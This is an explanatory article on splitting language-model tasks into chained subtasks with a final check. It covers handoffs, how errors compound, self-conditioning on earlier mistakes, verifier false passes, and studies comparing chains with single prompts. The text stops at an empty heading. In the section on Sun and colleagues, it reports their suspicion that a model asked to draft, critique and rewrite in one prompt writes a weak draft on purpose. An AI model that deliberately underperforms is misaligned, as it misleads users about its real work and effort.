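# Splitting multi-step language-model tasks into sequential subtasks with a final check: how it works and what reliability gains have been measured

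## What is a sequential subtask workflow, and how is one built?

In a sequential subtask workflow, a developer splits a multi-step task into smaller tasks, runs a language model on each in order, and passes the results of earlier runs to later ones. A final run of the model, or an ordinary program, then checks the finished answer before anyone relies on it. Practitioners also call this arrangement a chain, and the technique prompt chaining.

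Splitting a task into subtasks may help because a model that fails at a long task may still do each part well. But a workflow needs more runs, information can be lost between runs, and the final check can miss a wrong answer. Whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks depends on the task, the model, and how well a single request would have done with the same amount of computation.

### Calls, prompts and agents

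A language model continues the text it is given, which is called the prompt. One run from prompt to finished output is a model call. Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, estimate that ten tokens make about seven words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account in one call, and the context load is the number a given call has to attend to. Because a model usually picks its tokens with some randomness, the same prompt can produce a right answer on one call and a wrong one on the next. A call has no access to earlier calls unless the surrounding program copies their text into the new prompt.

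Models often do better on hard questions when the prompt asks them to write out their reasoning before the answer, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. A reasoning model is trained to do this without being asked. Its thinking budget is the maximum number of tokens it can use for this reasoning. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and chooses each action based on the result of the last one.

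These parts combine into three arrangements. With a single prompt, one call receives the whole task and returns the final answer, with or without reasoning first. A single-context agent works through all the steps in one growing conversation, so the prompt for each step includes all the earlier ones. A subtask workflow uses a fixed or planned sequence of calls, each of which solves one subtask with the outputs of earlier calls in its prompt. The information that one step passes to the next is called the handoff.

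A model that reasons step by step inside a single prompt also divides the task. According to Tran and Kiela, its intermediate results stay inside one chain of reasoning, while a workflow turns them into explicit messages. A program can read, test and correct those messages, but it can also drop something that a later step needed.

Self-consistency uses extra calls without splitting the task. A program sends the same prompt several times and takes the most common answer, so self-consistency is a natural alternative to any workflow that makes the same number of calls.

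### A ledger, from start to finish

In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) test workflows on a bookkeeping task that is easy to follow by hand. The model has to keep a running balance through a list of transactions, some of which refer to earlier ones only by number. Here is a six-entry ledger of the same kind, with an opening balance of 50,000.

| Entry | Transaction | Change | Balance |
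|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deposit of 1,200 | +1,200 | 51,200 |
| 2 | Hold H1, which sets aside 700 | −700 | 50,500 |
| 3 | Fee of 1% of the balance, rounded down | −505 | 49,995 |
| 4 | Withdrawal of 2,000 | −2,000 | 47,995 |
| 5 | Release of hold H1 | +700 | 48,695 |
| 6 | Reversal of entry 1 | −1,200 | 47,495 |

The model receives only the first two columns. A single prompt would contain all six entries and ask for the closing balance. A workflow divides the job among four roles, and Tran and Kiela's published prompts for their own sequential system illustrate three of them.

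The first is a planner. Tran and Kiela instruct it to break the task into the fewest necessary steps, with each step's output feeding the next. They also tell it not to answer the question itself. For the ledger, it might return two steps: apply entries 1 to 3, then apply entries 4 to 6.

Next, a worker carries out each step in its own model call. Each worker receives the original question, the full plan, its own instruction, the outputs of earlier steps and the entries it has to process. The first worker reports the three changes and a balance of 49,995. It must also report that hold H1 stands at 700 and that entry 1 was a deposit of 1,200. If it passed on only the balance, the second worker could apply the withdrawal correctly but could not process entries 5 and 6, because they give no amounts.

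An aggregator reads the step outputs and writes the final answer, here 47,495. Tran and Kiela tell it not to solve the question on its own.

Their system stops there. The fourth role is the verifier, which checks whether an output is correct and may be a model call, a separate model or a program. For the ledger, a simple program could add the six reported changes to the opening balance and compare the sum with the reported closing balance. This kind of test is called final verification when it is applied to the finished answer, and an intermediate check when it is applied to one worker's output before the next worker uses it.

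The sum test would catch an addition error. But if the second worker releases 70 instead of 700 and reports a closing balance of 46,865, the changes still add up, so the verifier accepts a wrong result (a false pass). A verifier can also reject a correct result (a false rejection). For example, a program that expects only digits might reject "47,495" because of the comma.

In outline, the whole loop looks like this:

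```
feedback = none
repeat at most MAX_ROUNDS times:
    plan    = planner(task, feedback)
    outputs = empty list
    for each step in plan:
        result = worker(task, plan, step, outputs)
        add result to outputs
    answer  = aggregator(task, outputs)
    verdict, feedback = verifier(task, outputs, answer)
    if verdict is "accept":
        return answer
return "no verified answer"
```

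One round on the six-entry ledger takes four model calls, or five if the verifier is also a model, compared with one call for the single prompt. Each rejection adds another round.

### What the builder has to decide

A developer who knows the task can write the steps once and reuse them for every case. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* reserves "workflow" for systems that follow predefined code paths and uses "agent" for those in which the model directs its own process. Fixed steps suit tasks that divide cleanly, such as writing an outline, checking it against some criteria and then writing the document. When nobody can list the subtasks in advance, as with a software change that may touch two files or twenty, a model has to write the plan.

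*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes problems that a model can break up all at once from those whose later steps depend on earlier results. For the second kind, the planner has to run again as results arrive. A model-written plan also adds a source of error, because a weak planner can choose poor steps that every worker then follows.

The next decision is how many steps to give each agent. Anchan and Sen gave each agent five transactions and a fresh conversation, and compared this workflow with a single-context agent that made one call per transaction. Each transaction added about 400 tokens, so the single agent's prompt reached about 40,000 tokens by the hundredth entry, while no prompt in the workflow exceeded about 2,500. Because the single agent reread its history at every step, it processed 2 million prompt tokens per hundred-entry ledger, compared with 0.2 million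 for the workflow. The workflow required nineteen handoffs between agents. Giving each agent one transaction would have shortened the prompts further but required ninety-nine handoffs.

The contents of each handoff matter as much as the number of handoffs. Passing on the full state, meaning everything that earlier steps saw and produced, loses nothing, but the context grows just as it does for a single agent. A free-text summary keeps the context short, but its writer must judge what later steps will need. A structured record, whose fields the builder chooses in advance, falls between the two. For example, Anchan and Sen asked for a note with the current balance, every open hold, and the number and amount of each of the last twelve transactions. Twelve was enough because no entry in their ledgers referred back further than that. In 100 trial handoffs with the open model gpt-oss-20b, 99 notes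 carried the balance over unchanged.

A fixed format also helps ensure that each step returns output the next step can use. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *PromptChainer*, watched engineers and designers build their own chains. A recurring problem was that a small edit to a prompt could break the chain by making a step return a numbered list where the next step expected short phrases. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by having the planner name every variable that passes between steps and by requiring structured output. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Chain prompts* recommends a lighter version, enclosing each piece of text in labelled tags.

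Structure helps less when nobody knows beforehand which facts will matter. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text games with hidden rules and compared two arrangements. In one, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In the other, a chain of eight agents played one round each, passing on only a note of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain, and for four of them the eighth agent had learned about as much as the single agent had after four rounds.

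Most of that loss came from writing each note from the previous one. On the ten games where each model lost most, Liu let the note-writer read the full record of earlier rounds while keeping the 300-character limit. This recovered 82% of the loss for gpt-6-astra, 70% for gpt-6.1-sol and 40% for the weaker gpt-5.6-terra. Asking gpt-6.1-sol for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open did not help. These games require agents to discover rules over several rounds, so the size of the loss probably does not carry over to bookkeeping tasks, which don't. It is still worth keeping the raw record outside the prompt and writing every new summary from it, because doing so takes little effort.

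The best format may also depend on which model receives the handoff. *AgentBaton* (2026) covers handoffs between a cheaper and a more capable model in the middle of a task. When the cheaper model handed over to the more capable one, passing the history as a log file generally matched or beat copying it into the prompt, and in most cases cost much less. When the more capable model handed over to the cheaper one, copying the history into the prompt worked better for two of the three capable models.

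Finally, the builder must decide what happens when the verifier rejects an answer. The workflow can retry the step, preferably with the verifier's reasons in the prompt. It can also ask a model to revise the existing answer, abstain, or pass the case to a person. Xu and colleagues combine several of these options. Their planner writes tests for every subtask, some as Python code and some as instructions for a model that acts as judge. A subtask fails if any of its tests fails. The worker gets up to three attempts, guided by the error message or the judge's explanation. If all three fail, the planner writes a new plan and work restarts from the beginning. After five plans, the system stops and reports failure.

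In runs with GPT-4.1 as planner and GPT-4o mini as worker, the loop was usually short, averaging from 1.17 plans per task on grade-school mathematics to 1.85 on a set of hard programming problems.

Some limit of this kind is essential because a model acting as judge can nearly always find something more to criticise. A later step can turn a wrong answer right (a repair), but it can also turn a right answer wrong (a harm). When the check rejects a right answer and the workflow retries, the retry creates a risk of harm that would not otherwise have existed.

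### Where the method comes from

The term "chaining" goes back to *AI Chains* by Wu, Terry and Cai (2022), first circulated in October 2021. They defined it as breaking a complex task into steps that a language model can each complete in an independent run, with the output of one or more steps used as input for the next. In their main example, a chain rewrites blunt feedback on a presentation. One call extracts the separate problems, another proposes remedies for each, and the last composes a friendly paragraph.

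"AI Chains" adapts its method from crowdsourcing, where organisers had long split jobs into small pieces for paid workers, as in the text-editing procedure Find-Fix-Verify. In a study with 20 participants, people got better results with a chain of prompts than with a single prompt about 82% of the time, using the same model for both. The chain interface also let them inspect and edit what passed between the steps, so the result reflects the combined effect of splitting the task and human correction.

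In chains of this sort, a person designed the steps. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) instead had the model choose them. The model first lists easier subproblems, then solves them in order, ending with the original problem. Each earlier question and answer is added to the prompt. For a word problem about repeated trips, the model first had to work out how long one trip takes, and then received the original question with that answer (five minutes) already in the prompt. The method did much better than chain-of-thought prompting on problems longer than the examples in the prompt.

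The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes two variants that followed within months. Decomposed prompting sends subproblems to a library of specialised prompts, while successive prompting chooses each new subproblem based on the answers so far. Later systems with planners, workers and verifiers, such as the one by Xu and colleagues, add tools, tests and replanning to the same scheme.

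Anthropic's documentation recommends chaining for complex tasks with several steps, but the company's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) recommends first trying the whole pipeline as a single agent, with the steps written into the prompt, and splitting it only if that agent cannot do the job reliably.

### Three things that "reliable" can mean

Claims that a workflow is "reliable" can refer to several quantities. The per-step success rate is the probability that a call does its step correctly when its inputs are correct. Anchan and Sen, for example, grade a worker on the change it applies to the balance, so that it is not marked down for an earlier mistake. The end-to-end success rate is the share of whole tasks whose final result is correct. Multiplying many per-step rates together can give a low end-to-end rate even when each one is high.

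The usual headline figure is average accuracy, which is the end-to-end success rate over all tasks and all tries. It leaves open whether a system that succeeds today will succeed again tomorrow on the same task. For that, researchers measure success on every one of k repeated tries, written pass^k, which came in with an agent benchmark called τ-bench. Its optimistic counterpart, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of k tries succeeds. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the standard estimates for a task with n tries and c successes, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a:

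pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Eight successes in ten tries give an average accuracy of 80%, a pass^3 of 56/120, or 47%, and a pass@3 of 100%. The formulas assume that no try affects a later one. This assumption fails if, for example, an agent has already issued a refund in an earlier try.

Two workflows with the same average can differ widely on these measures. Suppose workflow A always solves the same eight tasks out of ten and never the other two, while workflow B has an independent 80% chance on every task at every try. Both average 80%, but A's pass^3 is 80% and B's is 51%. If someone can recognise the right answer among several, B becomes the better choice, because its pass@3 is 99% and A's is still 80%.

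Such gaps are common. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, scores fell two- to threefold when agents had to succeed in all three tries rather than at least one. Yet *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that many papers on agents give only average accuracy, too often from a single run.

Consistent answers can still be wrong. Workflow A may give the same wrong answer every time it tries one of its two unsolved tasks. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical reasoning over patient records, therefore reports how often all tries agree, and splits that figure into agreement on the right verdict and agreement on a wrong one. A verifier that only compares repeated answers with each other will not detect an error when they all agree on a wrong verdict.

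The third quantity, the false-pass rate, is the share of all episodes that end incorrectly but pass the final check. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) reports 229 retail episodes, of which 92 ended correctly and 137 did not. A verifier at the end rejected 83 of the wrong results and 16 of the correct ones. In six other wrong episodes, the agent had not claimed to be finished. That left 48 false passes, or 21% of all episodes. Without the verifier's rejections, the rate would have been 57%.

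That is a large gain in one sense of reliability and a loss in another. The verifier corrected nothing, so the number of correct results that got through fell from 92 to at most 76. At least about 39% of the accepted results were still wrong, because 48 false passes were among at most 124 accepted results. The 21% and 39% figures describe the same verifier on the same episodes but use different denominators.

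## How do errors spread from one step to the next?

A mistake at one step can reach the final answer because later steps use the wrong result as input. It can also make new mistakes more likely in later steps. Even without either effect, a longer task gives a model more chances to fail.

### The product rule

Suppose that a task has n steps and that its result is correct only if every step is. The chance of getting the first two steps right is the chance of getting the first one right, times the chance of getting the second one right once the first is. Extending this to all n steps gives

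P(all n steps right) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here pᵢ is the per-step success rate of step i. If every step has the same rate p, the formula becomes the product rule:

end-to-end success rate = pⁿ

A model that gets 95% of steps right completes ten steps without error about 60% of the time, twenty steps about 36%, and fifty steps about 8%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the rule to find how long a task can be before the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

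n = ln(s) / ln(p)

If the target success rate for the whole task, s, is 50%, a model can complete about 14 steps at 95% accuracy per step, about 69 at 99%, and about 693 at 99.9%. A gain that looks negligible on a one-step test can therefore multiply the number of steps a model can complete.

Success rates compound in the same way for recent models. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, built 105 command-line tasks, most of them with six segments that each start from the state the previous one left. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. Over six segments, these rates fell to 47% and 16%. Because the averages are geometric means, multiplying them across the segments gives these results almost by construction. The figures show how a modest gap between models grows, but not that the pass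 rate stays constant from segment to segment.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the rule to time instead of steps. If an agent has the same risk of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task, doubling the task's length squares the success rate. The longest task an agent completes 80% of the time should then be about 0.32 times as long as the longest it completes 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the research organisation METR measured 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considers close enough given the noise in the data.

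### When the rule fails

The product rule assumes that every step has the same success rate, that all steps must be correct, and that nothing repairs a mistake later.

Per-step success rates usually differ between tasks. If a model makes no errors on the easy half of a set of fifty-step tasks and gets 90% of steps right on the hard half, its average per-step rate is 95%, and the rule predicts that it will complete 8% of the tasks. It would actually complete about 50%, nearly all of them easy ones. A task's difficulty affects all its steps, so failures cluster in the same tasks. An ambiguous instruction or an outdated input file can have the same effect.

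This clustering makes it hard to tell whether the risk of error changes as a model works. In the example, the risk is constant within each task, but the success rate over the whole set falls more and more slowly as tasks get longer, as it would if the risk fell with every step. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote. Later analyses, including one by Ord, still treated METR's data as evidence that the risk declines during a task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curves in those analyses cannot show whether it does, because a risk that rises within each task can produce the same curve.

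Repeated runs of the same task help because the task's difficulty is the same in each run. Using one release of METR's data, Zhao found that results from repeated runs of five frontier models were inconsistent with a constant or falling average risk. That finding rests on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and in a newer release it also depended on how METR had obtained the human task times.

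Many steps also do not have to be right. For example, an agent can open a useless web page and go back. On *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of tasks perfectly with a limit of 100 steps and 76.5% with a limit of 200. Long runs were often successful, so the number of actions in a log is a poor value for n.

Leaving out a necessary step can make the next segment of a task fail, but does not always do so. Huang and colleagues removed one essential step from the reference solution to a segment and replayed the rest. The next segment failed in 421 of 500 cases (84%). They had designed their tasks so that segments would depend on each other, so the failure rate is probably lower in tasks whose segments are less dependent.

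The arithmetic changes most when later steps can repair earlier errors. Suppose each step has a 5% chance of making a correct running result wrong and a 20% chance of making a wrong one right. The share of correct results then settles at 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05), or 80%, instead of falling towards zero. After ten steps it is 81%, compared with 60% without repair.

Such repair can happen within a single response. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that on some tasks requiring step-by-step computation, reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as models that answer more directly. On the logic test LogiQA2, however, the more direct models recovered slightly more often.

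### Why the rule favours neither design

Errors also compound within one long answer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) discusses a well-known argument that language models must fail at long outputs: if each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer is fully correct only 37% of the time. The paper objects that most tokens are easy to predict from their context and that only a few key tokens decide whether the answer is right. If an answer of n tokens has k key tokens, its chance of being correct is roughly

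(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non is the much lower rate on all others. Success still falls as k grows, but more slowly than the simple argument implies.

For a ledger with ten entries, a single prompt and a chain of ten workers must each produce ten correct balances, so both have a success rate of pⁿ, where p is the success rate per step and n is the number of steps. Splitting the task helps if it raises p or makes repair more likely, but it also adds handoffs that can fail. At a per-step rate of 95%, adding nine handoffs that each succeed 99% of the time, as in Anchan and Sen's trial, lowers end-to-end success from 60% to 55%. The per-step rate would have to rise to about 95.9% to break even.

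Sinha and colleagues tested a related choice by spreading a fixed number of additions over many short turns or a few long ones in the same conversation. No division of the work was best for both models they compared. Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns, while Gemma3-12B did best at either extreme and badly in between.

### How earlier mistakes affect later steps

Sinha and colleagues mainly studied whether p stays constant as a task gets longer. They designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The main tests covered Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all answering without written reasoning.

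All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The models made almost no errors when the researchers tested looking up numbers and adding pairs of numbers separately. The difficulty came from doing both while keeping a running total.

The researchers measured the per-step rate as Anchan and Sen did, scoring each update relative to the model's previous total. This rate fell as the conversation grew. Two possible causes were the growing context and the model's own mistakes in it. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

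Both causes mattered. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that the length of the context had an effect. Accuracy fell further as more errors were added to the history. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it arises because language models learn to continue a text, and a series of wrong answers makes another wrong answer a more likely continuation.

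Larger model size helped with only one of the two causes. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still became less accurate when it contained errors. With reasoning switched on, however, Qwen3 models had stable accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

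The researchers also tried to protect models that do not reason first. Telling a model to recheck its total at every turn helped Gemma3 models early on, but the checks soon filled the context window. Keeping only the most recent turns in the prompt worked better. A subtask workflow does something similar when it gives each worker a fresh conversation without the long record of mistakes. The worker still receives the latest result, though, and a fresh conversation does not correct any error in it.

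Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in one response. Without it, even the largest models tested could not handle more than six. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions at 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. Under the product rule, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 9,750 steps. However, a long list of additions is an easy case because a model can in principle add many of the numbers in parallel.

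### What newer experiments add

More recent models still do worse as the number of steps grows. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code for 3D worlds, GPT-6 Astra's score on one type of task was about a fifth as high at 13 steps as on short tasks. Claude Fable 5.1, running in the coding tool Claude Code, declined by a similar amount. These scores are for whole tasks and would fall even if the error rate per step stayed constant, so they do not show whether self-conditioning affects these models.

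Experiments that place mistakes in the context are more informative. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open models on multiple-choice science questions, with earlier wrong answers in the conversation. When the models chose wrongly, they repeated one of those answers more than 75% of the time, although some repeats would occur by chance with so few options.

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning models are immune, as the Qwen3 result had suggested. They gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong draft solutions to a problem, told the models to check the drafts, and asked for a new solution. On the harder problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, one wrong draft cut the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b from 52% to 18%, while GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 89% to 88%. On the 2025 competition, GPT-5 fell from 88% to 82% and Gemini 3 Pro from 94% to 90%. Labelling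 the draft as wrong did not restore accuracy in the open models tested this way.

In the running-total task, the words from every turn were still in the conversation, so a reasoning model could ignore the old totals and start again. In *Contextual Drag*, the context instead contained a wrong draft with a whole line of reasoning about the same problem, and the models' new solutions tended to follow its structure. This suggests giving each worker the original inputs as well as the previous result. It also suggests leaving failed attempts out of the prompt when a step is retried, at least with smaller models.

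A wrong value can persist even when it causes no new mistakes. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records and number each one, without written reasoning. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to the count once in the model's earlier output, and in all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number. When a program supplied the correct count before each new record, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs.

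The same experiment shows why a single per-step error rate can mislead. The risk of missing a repeated record, or of reporting a new one as a repeat, rose from 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, while errors in the arithmetic and copying for each record stayed near 0.4%. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the counter failed in every run, but the arithmetic and copying error rate did not clearly change.

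Correcting an agent's history does not correct the values it has already saved. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents after they had saved a wrong value, then let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. They measured the share of the next few items, usually including the wrong one, that were correct at the end. This share was 66% after a truthful note that named the error and gave the correct value, compared with 51% after a note with no useful content. Rewriting the history so that the agent appeared to have saved the correct value lowered the share from 50% to 44%, because the wrong value was still in place. A handoff should therefore report known errors and whether anyone has fixed them.

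Finding the step where a run went wrong is difficult for current models. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), GPT-5.5 identified the exact step in 21.9% of failed software runs and came within three steps of it in 48.7%. Researchers can avoid this problem by using questions with known answers and recording an answer after every step.

### A pipeline with a record of every step

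*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) measures how answers to multiple-choice questions change as they pass through three model calls. A planner proposes an answer, an executor answers after seeing the planner's answer, and a critic reviews both and gives the final answer. Despite their names, all three roles answer the whole question, so the study doesn't measure what happens when a task is split into smaller ones.

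Barrak tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude model that Barrak calls 3.5 Sonnet in the methods description and Sonnet 4 in the results. Barrak assigned the models to the three roles in eight configurations, three of which used one model for all three roles. The tests used 263 exam questions from AGIEval, 127 programming questions from PythonIO and 283 logic questions from LogiQA. Barrak compared each model alone with two pipelines. The simple pipeline passed on only the question and current answer, while the structured pipeline checked each output and passed it on in a fixed format.

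The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The pipeline results are for the same model in all three roles, except in the first-step column, which covers every structured configuration that begins with that model.

| Questions | Model | Alone | Simple pipeline | Structured, first step | Structured, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | Gemini | 92.4 | 91.6 | 92.6 | 93.5 |
| AGIEval | Claude | 58.2 | 89.0 | 86.6 | 89.7 |
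| AGIEval | GPT-4o | 43.7 | 57.4 | 59.5 | 77.2 |
| PythonIO | Gemini | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| PythonIO | Claude | 53.5 | 61.4 | 96.1 | 97.6 |
| PythonIO | GPT-4o | 69.3 | 73.2 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| LogiQA | Gemini | 84.5 | 81.3 | 84.8 | 85.2 |
| LogiQA | Claude | 79.5 | 79.6 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
| LogiQA | GPT-4o | 67.5 | 71.5 | 71.4 | 71.4 |

Barrak's results only partly support the conclusion that unstructured pipelines reduce accuracy and that structured handoffs prevent errors from building up. With the same model in every role, the simple pipeline beat the model alone in six of nine comparisons, tied in one and lost in two, both with Gemini.

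The largest gain with the structured pipeline was Claude's on PythonIO, from 61.4% to 97.6%. But Claude's first answer in that pipeline was already right 96.1% of the time, before any handoff or critique, so about 35 of the 36 points have some other cause. A different prompt or a different way of extracting the chosen letter from the response could explain the jump, but the published results do not identify the cause. Later steps helped most clearly for GPT-4o on AGIEval, where accuracy rose from 59.5% after the first step to 77.2% at the end.

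Barrak also reports how often each model repaired or harmed an answer. Claude has the highest repair rate as executor, at 10.0%, compared with 2.3% for GPT-4o and 1.3% for Gemini. These rates are shares of all answers, not just the wrong ones. Barrak describes them as covering all the experiments, but they match the AGIEval results exactly when converted into counts.

Across the eight configurations, planners gave 377 wrong answers to AGIEval questions. Executors repaired 101 of them and turned 11 right answers wrong, leaving 287 errors. Critics then repaired 78 errors and introduced 19 new ones, leaving 228. Executors and critics each repaired about 27% of the wrong answers they received and turned about 1% of the right ones wrong. Claude's high rate as executor is partly because it followed GPT-4o, the weakest planner, in one configuration. If each planner's errors were spread evenly over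 its configurations, Claude repaired about half of the wrong answers it received, and Gemini about one in seven.

Barrak attributes each remaining error to the earliest step whose mistake was not repaired. By this rule, at least 198 of the 228 errors (87%) are attributed to the planner, and Barrak infers that most lasting failures come from a flawed first step. But an error is also attributed to the planner when a question is too hard for all three calls and the planner's answer has no influence on the others. Gemini alone missed 20 AGIEval questions, and the three structured pipelines that began with Gemini ended with 17, 20 and 20 errors. Those pipelines might have missed mostly the same questions even if the later steps had never seen the planner's answer. Mishra (2026), in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, acknowledges the same weakness in a method that treats errors at neighbouring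 stages as evidence that one caused the other. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to run the later steps with and without the earlier answer, or replace it with a wrong one, as Serval did with the counter.

The structured pipelines cost about two to three times as much as a single model. Their median response times ranged from about 2 seconds in the lightest configurations to 20–25 seconds in the heaviest. Three Gemini calls in a row produced three more correct answers on AGIEval than Gemini alone, two more on LogiQA and no more on PythonIO.

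## When has splitting a task beaten a single prompt, and when has it lost?

Splitting a task has helped most when a single call gave the model too little room to reason, or when the subtasks were mostly independent. It has usually lost when later steps needed information that an earlier step left out. With recent models, it has also often lost to a single agent that keeps working in one conversation until the task is done.

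Few of the experiments behind these findings gave the chain and the single prompt equal computation. A chain calls the model several times instead of once, so it usually generates more text and gives the model more chances to reason. The single prompts also varied in quality. Some researchers refined theirs over several rounds, while others told the model to return only an answer.

### Early results, 2022 to 2024

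One of the largest gains came on a very simple task. Zhou and colleagues asked code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, to join the last letters of the words in a list, so that "think, machine" becomes "ke". They compared least-to-most prompting with a single chain-of-thought prompt on 500 lists of each length. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Words in the list | Chain-of-thought | Least-to-most |
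|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.2 | 94.0 |
| 6 | 69.2 | 88.4 |
| 8 | 50.2 | 83.0 |
| 10 | 39.8 | 76.4 |
| 12 | 31.8 | 74.0 |

With least-to-most prompting, the model split the list into growing sublists (the first word, the first two words, and so on) without error, then solved them in order. By the last call, it had the letters of the first eleven words and only had to add one more. With the chain-of-thought prompt, the model named all twelve letters and then joined them in one step. Most of the remaining errors with least-to-most prompting were letters dropped or repeated during joining, so keeping each join short probably helped.

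The success rate per word implied by the product rule fell from 95.8% to 90.9% with chain-of-thought prompting as the input grew from 4 to 12 words. With least-to-most prompting, it fell only from 98.5% to 97.5%.

The baseline was fairly strong. It used the same example lists, and raising the number of examples from two to eight lifted its accuracy on 12-word lists to only 38.4%. But splitting the task used far more computation, with about 13 calls for a 12-word list instead of one.

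The gap was even larger on SCAN, a benchmark in which a model translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions. On the test with long sequences, code-davinci-002 scored 99.7% with least-to-most prompting and 16.2% with chain-of-thought. Both methods used the same 14 translation examples, but least-to-most prompting also included examples of how to break up a long command.

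The gains are harder to measure for open-ended writing. In *Prompt Chaining or Stepwise Prompt?*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 draft a summary of a news article, criticise it and rewrite it, either in a chain of three calls or in one call whose prompt listed all three steps. Listing the steps makes the single prompt a reasonable comparison. GPT-4 then compared each final summary with a one-step summary of the same article. Over 100 articles, the chain won 77 comparisons and lost 9, while the single prompt won 53 and lost 18.

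Two postgraduate students compared the chain and the single prompt on 30 articles. With GPT-4 as the writer, the chain won 14 times and lost 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chain's summaries were about 20% longer than those from the single prompt. GPT-4 rated them as leaving out less than the plain summaries but containing more irrelevant material, so length may explain part of the preference.

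Sun and colleagues suspect that a model asked to do all three steps at once writes a weak draft on purpose, so that it has something to correct. Their results for GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral fit this idea, because both wrote worse drafts inside the single prompt than in a separate one. But GPT-4's draft inside the single prompt beat its separate draft 34 times and lost 26 times.

Roegiest and Chitta (2024), in *Answering Questions in Stages*, tested chains on contracts. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo had to read a clause and choose every answer that applied from a list of six or more. In the two-step version, the first call summarised the clause with the question in mind, and the second chose answers from the summary. Lawyers supplied the correct answers for about 200 clauses. The table shows how often the model chose exactly the right set, in percent.

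| Clause | Model | Plain single prompt | Detailed single prompt | Summary, then answer | Summary written with the options in view, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of control | GPT-4o | 47 | 49 | 51 | 57 |
| Change of control | GPT-4 Turbo | 55 | 41 | 50 | 66 |
| Assignment | GPT-4o | 84 | 83 | 73 | 83 |
| Assignment | GPT-4 Turbo | 81 | 79 | 84 | 80 |
| Insurance | GPT-4o | 51 | 48 | 51 | 58 |
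| Insurance | GPT-4 Turbo | 51 | 49 | 44 | 54 |
| Force majeure | GPT-4o | 68 | 63 | 54 | 68 |
| Force majeure | GPT-4 Turbo | 73 | 73 | 57 | 73 |

The chain helped on two of the four questions, and only when the first call included the answer options. Without them, the first call's summary sometimes left out information needed for the second. On force majeure clauses, which list the events that excuse a party from its obligations, accuracy was 14 to 16 points lower than with the plain single prompt.

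Two features of the study favour the chain. Roegiest and Chitta chose these questions because their existing single prompts did badly on them, and those prompts told the model to return only its choices. Only the chain's first call let the model write anything before choosing, and its summaries often named the options that applied. Some of the gain may come from this written reasoning rather than the second call.

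### What reasoning models changed

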